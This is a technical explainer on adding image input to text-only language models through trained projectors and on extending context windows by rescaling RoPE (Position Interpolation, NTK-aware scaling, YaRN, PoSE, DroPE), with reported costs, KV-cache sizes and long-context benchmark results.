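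In *fable-glm-vision*, the Hugging Face user 0xSero tried to repeat the method and had not seen the drop after about 800 steps. The attempt used a compressed GLM 5.2 with 32 of the original 256 experts, and trained the projector to find where to click in screenshots. It also had not yet reached the point at which Baseten saw its drop, so it is weak evidence either way.

#### The return of reasoning

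After this first stage, GLM 5.2 answered questions about images without its usual reasoning. The training answers contained no reasoning, but the language model's weights had not changed, so the projector must have learned to produce vectors that encourage a short answer, much as an instruction in the prompt would.

Baseten restored the reasoning with reinforcement learning, again training only the projector. The model did not reason at all in the first four batches of 512 examples, and in the fifth it reasoned in a single answer. Baseten reports that the update from that answer made reasoning more common, after which the reward rose quickly towards 0.8. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model already produces, so with less luck the recovery might have started later. Its speed fits Thinking Machines' finding that this kind of training needs very few trainable parameters.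 GLM 5.2 could already reason, and training only had to stop the projector from making reasoning less likely.

#### Recognising people

The finished model could recognize people whose names appeared nowhere in Baseten's data. Given a photograph of Stephen Hawking, it identified him 26% of the time. Its most common wrong answers were Albert Einstein, Richard Feynman and Oppenheimer. All three are famous physicists, so the image vectors seem to have conveyed the kind of person more reliably than his identity.

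As with LLaVA and Elon Musk, the encoder and the language model had probably each learned about Hawking in earlier training. Baseten says the model could name famous people who did not appear among the 66,000 images. The only evidence it gives is that the name "Hawking" is absent from the data for both training stages, but a search for names would miss an unlabelled picture.

#### Test scores

Baseten reports 55% on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, which it says matches Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. autotrust has also connected GLM 5.2 to an encoder, using the one from Google's Gemma 4. *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)* lists 52.0% on the ordinary MMMU validation set, eight points higher than autotrust's gpt-oss-120b build. Scores ranged from 70.8% in the humanities and social sciences to 43.3% in business. A model can answer some MMMU questions without seeing the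 image, so these figures overstate what the projectors add.

### Cost and speed

| Model | Part trained | Data | Reported cost | Score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 with gpt-oss-20b | All 21.2 billion parameters | About 380 billion tokens, then reinforcement learning | No total | 72.6% on MMMU | Its builders, Wang and colleagues |
| vision-gpt-oss-120b | Connector, about 68 million | Documents, charts, diagrams and photographs | None given | 43.7% on MMMU | Its builder, autotrust |
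| gpt-oss-vl-exp | Adapter and LoRA, 24.5 million | Mostly diagrams | About $20 | About 40% on 24 questions | Its builder, in *gpt-oss-vl-exp* |
| GLM-5.2-Vision | Projector, 49.5 million | 66,000 images, then reinforcement learning | None given | 55% on MMMU-Pro | Its builder, Baseten |

The computing power a retrofit needs depends heavily on the quality the builder wants. Wang and colleagues report GPU time only for the reinforcement learning of their 8-billion-parameter model, which took about 5,800 GPU-hours. The hobbyist needed seven GPU-hours for the whole project. Baseten trained few parameters, but each step still had to run the whole of GLM 5.2. The compressed version of that model takes up about 757GB and needs eight large data-centre GPUs to run, so the method is cheap only for people who already have access to such hardware.

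Once someone has published a projector, others can use it without repeating the training. Hartford's *GLM-5.2-Vision-GGUF* puts the encoder and projector in a separate file that works with many compressed versions of GLM 5.2. *GLM-5.2-TR3-Vision* combines Baseten's projector with a smaller version of the model that runs on four workstation GPUs. In *GLM 5.2 with vision!*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user called CosmicRaisins describes moving Baseten's vision addition to a cluster of four small desktop machines.

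Both models gained vision soon after release. InternVL3.5 appeared within four weeks of gpt-oss, even though its developers had to write their own fast code for gpt-oss-20b's attention layers. The model catalogue LLMReference already had a comparison that included GLM 5.2, *GLM-5.2 vs Kimi K2.6*, in mid-June 2026, at least two weeks before Baseten published. A developer who releases a strong text-only model should therefore expect a version with vision within weeks or a few months, though it may not be good.

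### Independent tests and use in agents

The builders measured all the scores in the table themselves, and Baseten stands to earn money from hosting its model. Apart from the test by Chou and colleagues, the outside evidence is informal. CosmicRaisins had used Baseten's model for a day, and only for reading text and classifying images. Another user in the thread said it worked correctly in OpenCode, a program for coding with AI, but gave no details.

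Some of these models may have had few users. The autotrust page for the gpt-oss-120b build showed two downloads in a month, and Baseten's page for its most thoroughly tested version showed 24. By contrast, Mixpeek's *InternVL3_5-GPT-OSS-20B-A4B-Preview*, a catalogue entry for the gpt-oss-20b version, lists about 53,000 downloads a month.

Only the InternVL3.5 version has published scores as an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. It found the right item on the screen 87.6% of the time on ScreenSpot-v2, but completed only 11.0% of the tasks in WindowsAgentArena and 9.5% in WebArena-Lite-v2. In the same comparison, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a smaller model built to operate computers, completed 15.9% and 17.5% of them. Finding an item on the screen is evidently much easier than completing a task, although these results date from 2025 and don't show what a stronger language model could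 do.

GLM 5.2 is a stronger language model, and Baseten's setup lets the vision version call tools and read up to a million tokens. But Baseten reports no agent scores, so it is unclear how well the model can combine these abilities. An agent that clicks on a screen needs precise coordinates, and *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)* warns that autotrust's version can't provide them. One user in the Nvidia thread had heard similar doubts about vision versions of "DS4 Flash", apparently DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Other uses need less precision. For example, a coding agent could find a layout fault in a screenshot of a web page, then correct the code without clicking anything.

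## How a context window is extended

Changing one formula in RoPE, the rotation that marks each token's position, can extend a model's context window, whereas image input requires a new network. A model fails on texts longer than those it was trained on because the rotation reaches angles that did not occur in training. Most extension methods slow the rotation to keep the angles within the trained range, then briefly train the model to adapt to the change.

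### How RoPE marks a position

Each attention layer has several heads, which compute attention in parallel with their own queries and keys. In Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta that several of these experiments use, every query and key in a head has d = 128 numbers. RoPE groups them into 64 pairs, from i = 0 to i = 63, and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. At position m, it turns pair i by the angle

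m × θ_i, where θ_i = 10000^(−2i/d)

The angles are in radians, so a full turn is 2π, or about 6.28. Turning an arrow changes its direction but not its length. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes that RoPE can therefore add position information without making any query or key larger.

The product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose that before the rotation, pair i of a query points in direction a and pair i of a key points in direction b. If the query is at position m and the key is at position n, the pair contributes this much to the attention score:

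|q_i| |k_i| cos((a + mθ_i) − (b + nθ_i)) = |q_i| |k_i| cos(a − b + (m − n)θ_i)

The positions appear only as the difference m − n. The whole score is the sum of 64 such terms, so it depends on how far apart the two tokens are and not on where they are in the document.

The pairs turn at very different speeds. Pair 0 turns by one radian per token and completes a full turn about every six tokens, while pair 63 takes about 54,400 tokens. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that attention heads that look for a token at a particular distance, such as the previous word, rely mostly on fast pairs, while heads that look for related content rely mostly on slow ones.

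### Why a model fails beyond its trained length

A model whose attention depends only on distance can still have trouble with a longer document, because the document contains longer distances than the training texts did. Llama 2 trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, over which pair 63 turns by only 27 degrees. Two tokens 8,192 positions apart would put it at 54 degrees, an angle it never reached in training, so the model has not learned how to handle it. Pair 0 doesn't have this problem because it completes about 650 turns in 4,096 tokens and has passed through every angle many times.

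Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) show in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* that attention scores can become very large at distances the model has not seen. As a function of distance, a score is a sum of many cosines. Such a sum can take almost any shape, so it can be small at every distance seen in training and enormous just outside that range. The researchers fitted such sums to random points at distances of up to 2,048 tokens, the trained length of the original LLaMA. The fitted curves stayed roughly between −1 and 1 within that range but could exceed 8,000 beyond it. The points did not come from a real model, so this shows only that such scores are possible, not that LLaMA produces them.

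Scores of that size would explain why the damage also affects nearby text. The softmax function gives nearly all the weight to a token whose score is far above the rest, so the others get almost none. Chen and colleagues report that a model with a 2,048-token window can't answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence is at position 2,900, 100 tokens away.

Researchers usually measure the failure by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On PG-19, a collection of books, LLaMA 7B's perplexity was 7.20 when it read 2,048 tokens at a time and rose above 1,000 when it read 4,096.

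Fine-tuning a model on longer texts extends its context window very slowly. After more than 10,000 training steps with a window of 8,192 tokens, LLaMA 7B could find a hidden number only up to 2,560 tokens back.

### Position Interpolation

In June 2023 Chen and colleagues, at Meta, published a much faster method. A developer called kaiokendev had found the same method independently and described it in a blog post shortly before. To extend a window from L to L′ tokens, Position Interpolation replaces each position m before the rotation:

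m becomes mL/L′

The ratio s = L′/L is the scale factor, and every pair now turns s times more slowly. With a window extended from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, position 8,000 gets the angles that position 2,000 had before, and position 8,001 gets those of position 2,000.25. The model was never trained on fractional positions, but cosines change smoothly, so the score should be close to the scores at the whole numbers on either side.

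Chen and colleagues prove a version of this. Let h be the largest product of a query pair and a key pair. Between two neighbouring whole-number distances, the score departs from a straight line by at most d × h / 294.73. The general bound for distances outside the trained range is at least 2 × d × h, about 600 times as large. This comparison somewhat overstates interpolation's advantage, because the smaller bound covers only the departure from a straight line, while the larger covers the entire score.

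The models still needed some training to adapt. Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters for 1,000 steps, with 64 or 128 sequences per step. That is about 0.5 billion tokens for a window of 8,192 and 4.2 billion for one of 32,768. They used 32 A100 GPUs for most of the 8,192-token models and 128 for the rest, mainly to have enough memory.

| Window of LLaMA 7B | Before training | After 200 steps | After 1,000 steps |
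|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 16.10 | 7.12 | 6.95 |
| 16,384 tokens | 112.13 | 7.05 | 6.83 |

These perplexities are for PG-19 with each window full. Within 200 steps, both models predicted books better than the original did with 2,048 tokens. The 32,768-token version reached a perplexity of 6.77. However, on a set of mathematical papers, its perplexity rose from 2.24 at 16,384 tokens to 2.48 at 32,768, so using the second half of the window made its predictions worse.

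The method also harms performance on short texts. With a scale factor of 16, moving from one token to the next turns pair 0 by less than 4 degrees instead of 57, which makes it harder for the model to tell neighbouring words apart. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a short passage, LLaMA 7B's score fell from 76.1 to 73.2 with a window of 8,192 tokens and to 64.7 with a window of 32,768. Other scores fell less, and Chen and colleagues suggest that BoolQ may require close attention to word order.

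### NTK-aware scaling

The loss on short texts suggests slowing only the pairs that need it. A Reddit user called bloc97 proposed a way to do this in June 2023, and Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, later set out the mathematics. NTK-aware scaling takes its name from neural tangent kernel theory, which predicts that networks have trouble learning fine detail when their inputs lack fast-changing components. It leaves the positions alone and changes the base b = 10,000 in the formula for θ_i:

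b′ = b × s^(d/(d − 2))

Replacing b with b′ makes pair i turn s^(2i/(d − 2)) times more slowly. Pair 0 has an exponent of 0, so its speed doesn't change. In a 128-number head, pair 63 has an exponent of 126/126 = 1, so it slows by the full factor s. The other pairs slow by factors between 1 and s. For s = 16, the new base is about 167,000.

NTK-aware scaling worked much better than Position Interpolation on models with no further training. Peng and colleagues extended LLaMA 7B's context window by a factor of eight and tested the model on mathematical documents from the Proof-pile dataset. At 8,192 tokens, the perplexity was 4.24 with NTK-aware scaling and more than 10 with Position Interpolation. But at 16,384 tokens, the length the scale factor was meant to allow, the perplexity with NTK-aware scaling was also above 10.

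Raising the base falls short of the target length because many of the slow pairs slow down by less than s, so they still reach unfamiliar angles before the end of the longer window. A user can compensate by choosing a larger s than the target calls for, but finding a good value takes trial and error. Meta set the base to one million by hand for its Code Llama models.

### YaRN

YaRN, short for "yet another RoPE extension method", decides separately for each pair. Peng and colleagues begin with the pair's wavelength, the number of tokens it needs for a full turn, and count how many turns it completes within the trained length:

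λ_i = 2π / θ_i

r_i = L / λ_i

A pair that completes many turns has already met every angle, so YaRN leaves it unchanged. A pair that completes less than one turn would reach new angles in a longer text, so YaRN slows it by the full factor s. The pairs in between get a mixture, set by a weight γ that rises from 0 to 1. Peng and colleagues recommend thresholds of 1 and 32 turns for Llama models:

- If r_i is below 1, γ = 0.
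- If r_i is above 32, γ = 1.
- Otherwise, γ = (r_i − 1) / 31.

New speed = (1 − γ) × θ_i / s + γ × θ_i

For Llama 2, with d = 128 and L = 4,096, the number of turns simplifies to r_i = 651.9 × 10^(−i/16). It is above 32 for pairs 0 to 20 and below 1 for pairs 46 to 63, so YaRN leaves 21 pairs unchanged, blends 25 and fully interpolates 18. Pair 32, for example, completes 6.52 turns. Its γ is 5.52/31 = 0.178, and with s = 16 its new speed is 0.822/16 + 0.178 = 0.229 times the old one.

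The last three columns below give the number of times more slowly each pair turns when s = 16.

| Pair | Tokens per full turn | Turns in 4,096 tokens | Position Interpolation | NTK-aware | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 652 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 112 | 36.7 | 16 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 32 | 628 | 6.5 | 16 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 55 | 17,206 | 0.24 | 16 | 11.3 | 16 |
| 63 | 54,410 | 0.08 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

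Pair 55 shows the weakness of NTK-aware scaling. The pair's rotation slows by a factor of 11.3, but the text grows by a factor of 16, so by the end of the text the pair has turned 42% further than it ever did in training.

YaRN also makes attention more selective. It divides the scores by a temperature t before the softmax, where

√(1/t) = 0.1 ln(s) + 1

The software multiplies every query and key by this number, so each score is multiplied by its square. For s = 16, the number is 1.28 and the scores become 1.63 times as large. A longer text spreads attention over more tokens, and larger scores probably help the model keep its attention on the relevant ones. Peng and colleagues found the formula by trying many values on LLaMA models of four sizes. The best value varied little between documents or between positions within a document.

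The methods were compared on LLaMA 7B, with its context window extended from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens. The figures are perplexities on Proof-pile, where the original model scored 4.05 at 2,048 tokens.

| Method | No training, at 32,768 | After 400 steps, at 2,048 | After 400 steps, at 16,384 | After 400 steps, at 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position Interpolation | Over 100 | 5.70 | 3.97 | 3.57 |
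| NTK-aware | Over 10 | 4.39 | 3.21 | 8.49 |
| YaRN without the temperature | Over 10 | 4.14 | 3.12 | 2.81 |
| YaRN | 3.45 | 4.19 | 3.09 | 2.77 |

The temperature matters a lot without training but very little after it, so a model can evidently learn much the same adjustment in 400 steps. Position Interpolation also improves with more training. When Peng and colleagues compared Llama 2 models extended to 8,192 tokens, 1,000 steps of Position Interpolation gave a perplexity of 3.34 and 400 steps of YaRN gave 3.35, so YaRN's main benefit for a small extension is shorter training.

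For larger extensions, they trained Llama 2 7B for 400 steps on batches of 64 book segments, each about 65,000 tokens long. The training covered about 1.7 billion tokens and took 256 GPU-hours, or 32 hours on a machine with eight A100s. The model's perplexity on Proof-pile was 2.42 at 65,536 tokens. They then doubled the scale factor to 32 and trained for another 200 steps on segments of the same length. The resulting model had a perplexity of 2.37 at 131,072 tokens, twice the length of the segments it was trained on.

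Peng and colleagues claim that YaRN can replace Position Interpolation "with no downsides". Models extended with YaRN perform a little worse on short texts than the originals. On MMLU, the 131,072-token version of Llama 2 7B scored 41.7, against 43.8 for the original, and the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 55.8 to 51.9.

Users can avoid this loss by making the scale factor depend on the length of the current text, l:

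s = max(1, l/L)

The model then processes texts within the original window exactly as before, and applies only as much scaling to longer ones as they need. Peng and colleagues call this dynamic scaling. It complicates the software, because models normally store the keys of earlier tokens after rotating them, and every change in s changes the rotation. The software has to store the keys unrotated instead.

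### What perplexity can hide

A model can have a low perplexity on a long text without using all of it, because most words are fairly predictable from the few hundred before them. Gelberg and colleagues tested this by using YaRN to extend a model to twice its trained length, without further training, and comparing it with the unextended model reading only the most recent part of the text. Both kept a steady perplexity, but neither could retrieve a fact from far back in the text. The perplexity of 3.45 for YaRN without further training is therefore weak evidence that the extension worked.

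Training helps, but researchers disagree about how much. Peng and colleagues' 131,072-token models found a five-digit passkey in 99.4% of trials. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) reports that models extended with minimal training fail even simple retrieval tests, and it names both Position Interpolation and YaRN. The difficulty of the tests may explain part of the difference. The passkey is easy to pick out because the surrounding text repeats a few sentences about green grass and blue sky. A model's effective context length, the longest input on which it still does a task well, can be much shorter with realistic documents.

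### Cheaper training for long windows

Training on full-length texts takes a lot of compute because attention compares every token with all the earlier ones. A text 32 times as long requires about a thousand times as many comparisons. It also takes a lot of memory, because the GPUs must store intermediate results for every token until the gradients are computed. Hugging Face's *Training Beyond 1M Tokens* describes training on single sequences of about a million tokens, which would ordinarily need 288GB of memory on each GPU. Its methods reduce this to 56GB, and each sequence takes just over six minutes.

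PoSE, or positional skip-wise training, extends a context window without training on long texts. *PoSE* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) kept every training example at 2,048 tokens but changed the position numbers. It cut each example into two chunks of random length and added a random skip to the positions in the second. For a target window of 16,384 tokens, one example might number its first 800 tokens from 0 to 799 and the other 1,248 from 10,800 to 12,047. Over many examples, the training covers every distance between tokens up to the target.

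Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B this way, combining PoSE with Position Interpolation, for 1,000 steps on eight older V100 GPUs, using about 131 million tokens. At 16,384 tokens, the model's perplexity on government reports was 4.60, against 4.59 for a model trained on texts of the full length. It also found the passkey at least 90% of the time throughout its window.

The results were less convincing at 128,000 tokens. With YaRN, perplexity on books rose from 9.32 at 32,000 tokens to 11.33 at 128,000, although it should have fallen if the model was making good use of the extra text. NTK-aware scaling did far worse, at 34.80. PoSE teaches a model to handle large distances, but its training examples contain no real long documents, so the model can't learn from them how to use distant text.

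LongLoRA, from 2023, trains on texts of the target length. It reduces the computation by letting tokens attend only within short, shifted blocks, which approximates full attention. LongRoPE, from 2024, searches for a separate scaling factor for each pair of dimensions in the position encoding instead of using a formula, and claims windows of more than two million tokens.

### Removing the position encoding

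Gelberg and colleagues argue that all these rescaling methods change which distant tokens receive attention. To keep the slowest pairs within the angles seen in training, any method must slow them by at least the factor s, but models use those pairs to match content over long distances. Further training can correct this change in attention.

Gelberg and colleagues' alternative, DroPE, removes RoPE from a finished model and then trains the model for a while at its original context length. The model can still infer word order because each token attends only to the ones before it. However, they found that models trained without position encoding from the beginning learn more slowly and end up worse. They argue that position encoding is useful as a temporary support during pretraining.

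A model of half a billion parameters was trained on 14 billion tokens with RoPE, then on 2 billion without it. It was tested at twice its trained length on retrieving one particular fact from among several hidden in a text, and succeeded 41.6% of the time. A RoPE model scored 19.4% with NTK-aware scaling and 0.5% with YaRN, while a model trained without position encoding from the start scored 36.2%.

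DroPE can also be applied to released models. After 20 billion tokens of retraining, Llama 2 7B averaged 26.1 on three long-document tasks, compared with 20.0 for the original model, 21.9 with NTK-aware scaling and 19.1 with YaRN. This comparison favours DroPE, because the models using NTK-aware scaling and YaRN had no further training. YaRN's own recipe for extending the context window to 65,536 tokens trains on about a twelfth as many tokens as DroPE used here, although in much longer sequences. A fair test would give both methods the same computing budget and include models with more than seven billion parameters.

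Removing position encoding also doesn't guarantee that a model will work at any length. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) found that models without it develop their own position signals. Beyond the trained window, these signals go out of range too, and attention collapses.

Other researchers have tried designs between the two extremes. Gelberg and colleagues list several from 2025, including SWAN-GPT and p-RoPE. RoPE remains standard for now. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls it a core component of modern language, vision and 3D models, and presents a faster way to calculate it that gives the same result. Rescaling therefore still applies to most downloadable models.

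### The memory a long context needs

None of the rescaling methods reduces the memory needed to read a long text. As a model generates an answer, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new one. Engineers call this store the KV cache. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number:

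2 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 2 bytes = 524,288 bytes, or 0.5 MiB, per token

The cache takes up 2 GiB at 4,096 tokens and 64 GiB at 131,072 tokens, which is nearly five times as much as the model's weights at 16 bits each. At the longer length, the cache and weights together no longer fit on an 80GB GPU, and a second user with a document of the same length would need another 64 GiB.

Grouped-query attention reduces the cache by making several heads share one set of keys and values. Each head keeps its own queries, so heads in the same group can still attend to different tokens even though they use the same keys. If Llama 2 7B had 8 sets of keys and values in each layer instead of 32, its cache would take 0.125 MiB per token and 16 GiB at 131,072 tokens. Developers normally choose this design before pretraining. Adding it to a released model would require merging the existing sets of keys and values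 and then retraining the model to use the merged sets.

gpt-oss-120b already uses grouped-query attention, with 8 sets of keys and values in each layer and only 64 numbers in each key or value. The 18 layers with a 128-token band add almost nothing to the cache. The other 18 layers need

2 × 18 × 8 × 64 × 2 bytes = 36,864 bytes, or 36 KiB, per token

This comes to 4.5 GiB for the full window of 131,072 tokens, about a fourteenth of what the much smaller Llama 2 7B would need. Doubling the window with a larger YaRN factor would add another 4.5 GiB, but reading a text that filled it would take about four times as many comparisons in those 18 layers.

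## What a longer context window adds in practice

A model's effective context length, often well short of its context window, depends on the task. A model might find a name anywhere in a report of 128K tokens but fail to work out which names appear most often. (K stands for 1,024 tokens, so 128K is 131,072.)

### Tests of effective length

Perplexity overstates how well extended models use long context because it depends mostly on nearby words, although distant text helps a little with many predictions. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that three models' perplexity fell steadily as their context grew from 2K to 64K tokens. In almost every setting, doubling the context improved the prediction of more than 40% of tokens. LongPPL, a variant described in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), measures the use of distant text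 more directly by counting only the tokens that a reference model predicts clearly better with the full text than with a short piece of it.

In needle tests, such as the passkey test, a model has to find a fact (the "needle") hidden in a long text. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduced a test about whole novels, argues that the needle is easier to find because it is unrelated to the text around it. The question also usually repeats words from the needle, so the model only has to match them.

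*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) has 13 harder tasks. In some, the model must find one needle among many similar ones or return several at once. In others, it follows a chain of variables (X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and so on), lists the most common words in a long list, or answers questions from documents mixed with irrelevant ones. Most of the 17 models tested were nearly perfect on the basic needle test but did much worse on these tasks as the text grew. The paper defines a model's effective length as the longest tested length at which its average score stays above 85.6%, Llama 2 7B's score at 4K tokens.

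| Model | Claimed window | Effective length | Score at 4K | Score at 32K | Score at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 64K | 96.5 | 94.8 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2 72B | 128K | 32K | 96.9 | 94.1 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, extended by Gradient | 1 million | 16K | 95.1 | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Together 7B | 32K | 4K | 88.2 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| LongAlpaca 13B | 32K | Below 4K | 60.6 | 43.6 | 0.0 |

The cutoff can make a gradual decline look like a sudden failure. A version of Meta's Llama 3 70B whose context window the company Gradient had extended missed the threshold at 32K by only 0.2 points. At 128K it scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had trained at that length.

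The errors of another model, Yi-34B, show how a model can fail on a text that fits in its window. In the common-words task at 128K, it copied more than 80% of its output from the sample answer at the start of the prompt, which it never did with short texts. When it answered questions from documents, adding irrelevant documents lowered its accuracy towards its score with no documents.

RULER's tasks are artificial, and Hsieh and colleagues caution that they could not check how well the scores predict performance on realistic ones. *HELMET* (2024) includes a more practical test, HELMET-RAG, in which the model answers factual questions using passages from a search. *Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that *HELMET* found this test to be the most efficient predictor of performance on other long-context tasks.

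*NOLIMA* (2025) introduced a needle test in which the question and the needle share as few words as possible. For example, the text might mention that a character lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who has been to Paris. The model has to connect the two by meaning, which is often what a reader of a real document needs.

### Several extensions of one model

Published results for extension methods are hard to compare because each group starts from a different model and trains on different data. *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) extended Llama 2 7B from 4K to 32K tokens with each of the main methods, using the same billion tokens of data for those that needed training.

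| Method | Further training | Perplexity on books at 32K | Needle | Many examples in the prompt | LongBench | RULER at 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic NTK | Yes | 5.79 | 83.7 | 71.0 | 35.3 | 59.4 |
| Position Interpolation | Yes | 5.85 | 42.1 | 75.5 | 33.5 | 57.7 |
| YaRN | Yes | 5.85 | 46.7 | 75.0 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| LongLoRA | Yes | 9.89 | 20.3 | 55.5 | 23.3 | 3.5 |
| Self-Extend | No | 6.11 | 25.8 | 72.0 | 33.6 | 29.5 |
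| NTK-aware scaling | No | 14.52 | 18.8 | 64.5 | 25.5 | 0.7 |

Dynamic NTK adjusts the RoPE base to the length of the text. Self-Extend keeps nearby positions unchanged and gives each group of more distant tokens a single position number.

Lu and colleagues conclude that perplexity is a good general guide to long-context performance. It does identify clear failures, such as LongLoRA. But Position Interpolation and YaRN both had a perplexity of 5.85, and YaRN scored 21 points lower on RULER. (The study's detailed results give 5.95 and 5.93 instead, still almost a tie.) The basic needle test didn't distinguish them either, since both found the needle within 32K and failed beyond it, which probably explains their low averages.

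The study is less reliable as a ranking of the methods, because Lu and colleagues searched for a good scale factor for dynamic NTK but kept the original settings for YaRN and Position Interpolation. They also acknowledge that a single training recipe may suit some methods better than others.

Even the best extension, dynamic NTK, added little on LongBench, a collection of tasks such as answering questions about documents and summarising them. The original model, which was given only 4K tokens of each text, averaged 32.9, and the extended model averaged 35.3. The texts averaged about 7,500 tokens, which left much of the longer window unused. On the two code-completion tasks, whose texts mostly fit in the original window, scores fell from 68.2 to 56.8 and from 61.7 to 49.1. A user who works mainly with short texts could lose more from such an extension than they gain.

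### Results for newer open models

Tang and colleagues, at Nvidia, took three base models from the Qwen3 family from 32K to 128K without any further training. They compared existing methods with their own, Jet-Long, which is a version of Self-Extend that adapts to the length of the text. Tokens within 2,048 positions of each other keep their normal rotation. For more distant tokens, Jet-Long divides each position number by G and rounds down, where L is the current length and w is the original window:

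G = max(1, L/w rounded up)

A text of 100,000 tokens is 3.05 times the original window, so G is 4 and each group of four neighbouring tokens shares a number. For texts of 32K tokens or fewer, G is 1 and the model works as released.

| Method | RULER, 1.7B model | RULER, 8B model | HELMET-RAG, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extension | 60.9 | 73.1 | 47.2 |
| YaRN | 53.0 | 78.5 | 53.4 |
| Dynamic NTK | 69.1 | 83.5 | 55.6 |
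| Self-Extend | 67.9 | 84.7 | 56.9 |
| Jet-Long | 73.9 | 86.7 | 57.3 |

The RULER scores are averages over six lengths from 4K to 128K. With YaRN, the smallest model scored lower than with no extension. Four of the six lengths already fit in the original window, and YaRN with a fixed factor also changes how the model processes text of those lengths. Self-Extend did much better here than on Llama 2. The task was easier, because the windows grew by a factor of four instead of eight, and none of the competing methods had further training. Tang and colleagues designed the winning method and chose the settings for the other methods, so its lead of about two points over Self-Extend on the 8B model needs independent confirmation.

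Training on long texts seems to help more than the choice of formula for stretching positions. *EngGPT2* (2026) used YaRN to extend two versions of the Italian open model of that name past 64K. Accuracy on RULER fell sharply for the version without long-text training and held up much better for the version with it. The first version also needed a scale factor of 16, against 2 for the second, so stretching the positions further may have caused part of its drop. *TuringLLM* (2026) applied YaRN to its own model, which had been trained on progressively longer texts, and reports only a gradual decline up to 512K.

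Independent figures cover only shorter lengths. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) compares RULER scores at 4K and 32K. Qwen3-8B fell from 94.8% to 91.0% and Llama 3.1 8B from 95.0% to 87.3%. Velvet-14B, with a reported window of 128K, scored 85.5% at 4K and zero at 32K. gpt-oss-20b declined only slightly, from 79.6% to 77.1%, but both scores are below the 85.6% threshold, so it would have no effective length. Judging a model therefore requires both its score at each length and its decline as length increases.

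How well a model scores at 32K depends on the kind of test. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a question-answering task fell from 85.2% at 4K to 75.4% at 32K. On NoLiMa, which tests whether a model can connect facts by meaning, it fell from 30.6% to 4.0%, although 32K is within the window the model had at release. The paper's method, which adjusts RoPE according to the question, raised the NoLiMa score at 32K only to 8.3%. Extending such a model to 128K would let it take in more text, but it already has trouble connecting facts at 32K.

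### Learning from many examples

A longer window also lets a user teach a model a task without changing its weights, by putting hundreds or thousands of worked examples in the prompt. This is called many-shot in-context learning.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested Llama 2 7B and two versions that other groups had fine-tuned for context windows of 32K and 80K tokens. They used five datasets of short texts that the model must label. In Banking-77, for example, it chooses among 77 reasons for a customer to contact a bank. They tested each model on 250 texts from each dataset, averaged the results over ten random orderings of the examples in the prompt, and let the model output only valid labels.

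The table gives the best accuracy reached with any number of examples. The original window held between 100 and 162 examples, and the 80K window held up to 2,000.

| Dataset | Labels | 4K window, random examples | 80K window, random examples | 4K window, similar examples | 80K window, similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 94.3 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4 | 77.2 | 78.8 | 83.9 |
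| NLU | 68 | 76.9 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 89.6 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4 | 88.1 | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9 | 89.3 | 87.6 | 93.8 |

Going from 10 random examples to 1,000 raised the 80K model's accuracy by an average of 36.8 points. The extended models performed about as well as the original when given the same short prompts, so most of this gain came from the extra examples. Accuracy levelled off before the window was full. The 80K model reached 95% of its best accuracy with 75 examples on TREC and 1,000 on Clinic-150, and it generally needed more examples when there were more labels. The benefit was small on SAMSum, a conversation summarising task, where a score measuring similarity to human summaries rose from 79.8 to 81.2.

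#### Comparison with search and fine-tuning

The columns for similar examples give the results when BM25, a standard search program, picked the examples closest in wording to each test question. With these examples, the original 4K model beat the 80K model with random examples on four of the five datasets. A user who wants to sort customer messages could therefore get most of the benefit without extending the context window. But search requires the model to process a new set of examples for each question, whereas it can process one long random set once and store the keys and values. Search also helps less as the prompt grows. On Banking-77, its advantage over random choice fell from 51.5 points with one example to 4.9 with 1,500.

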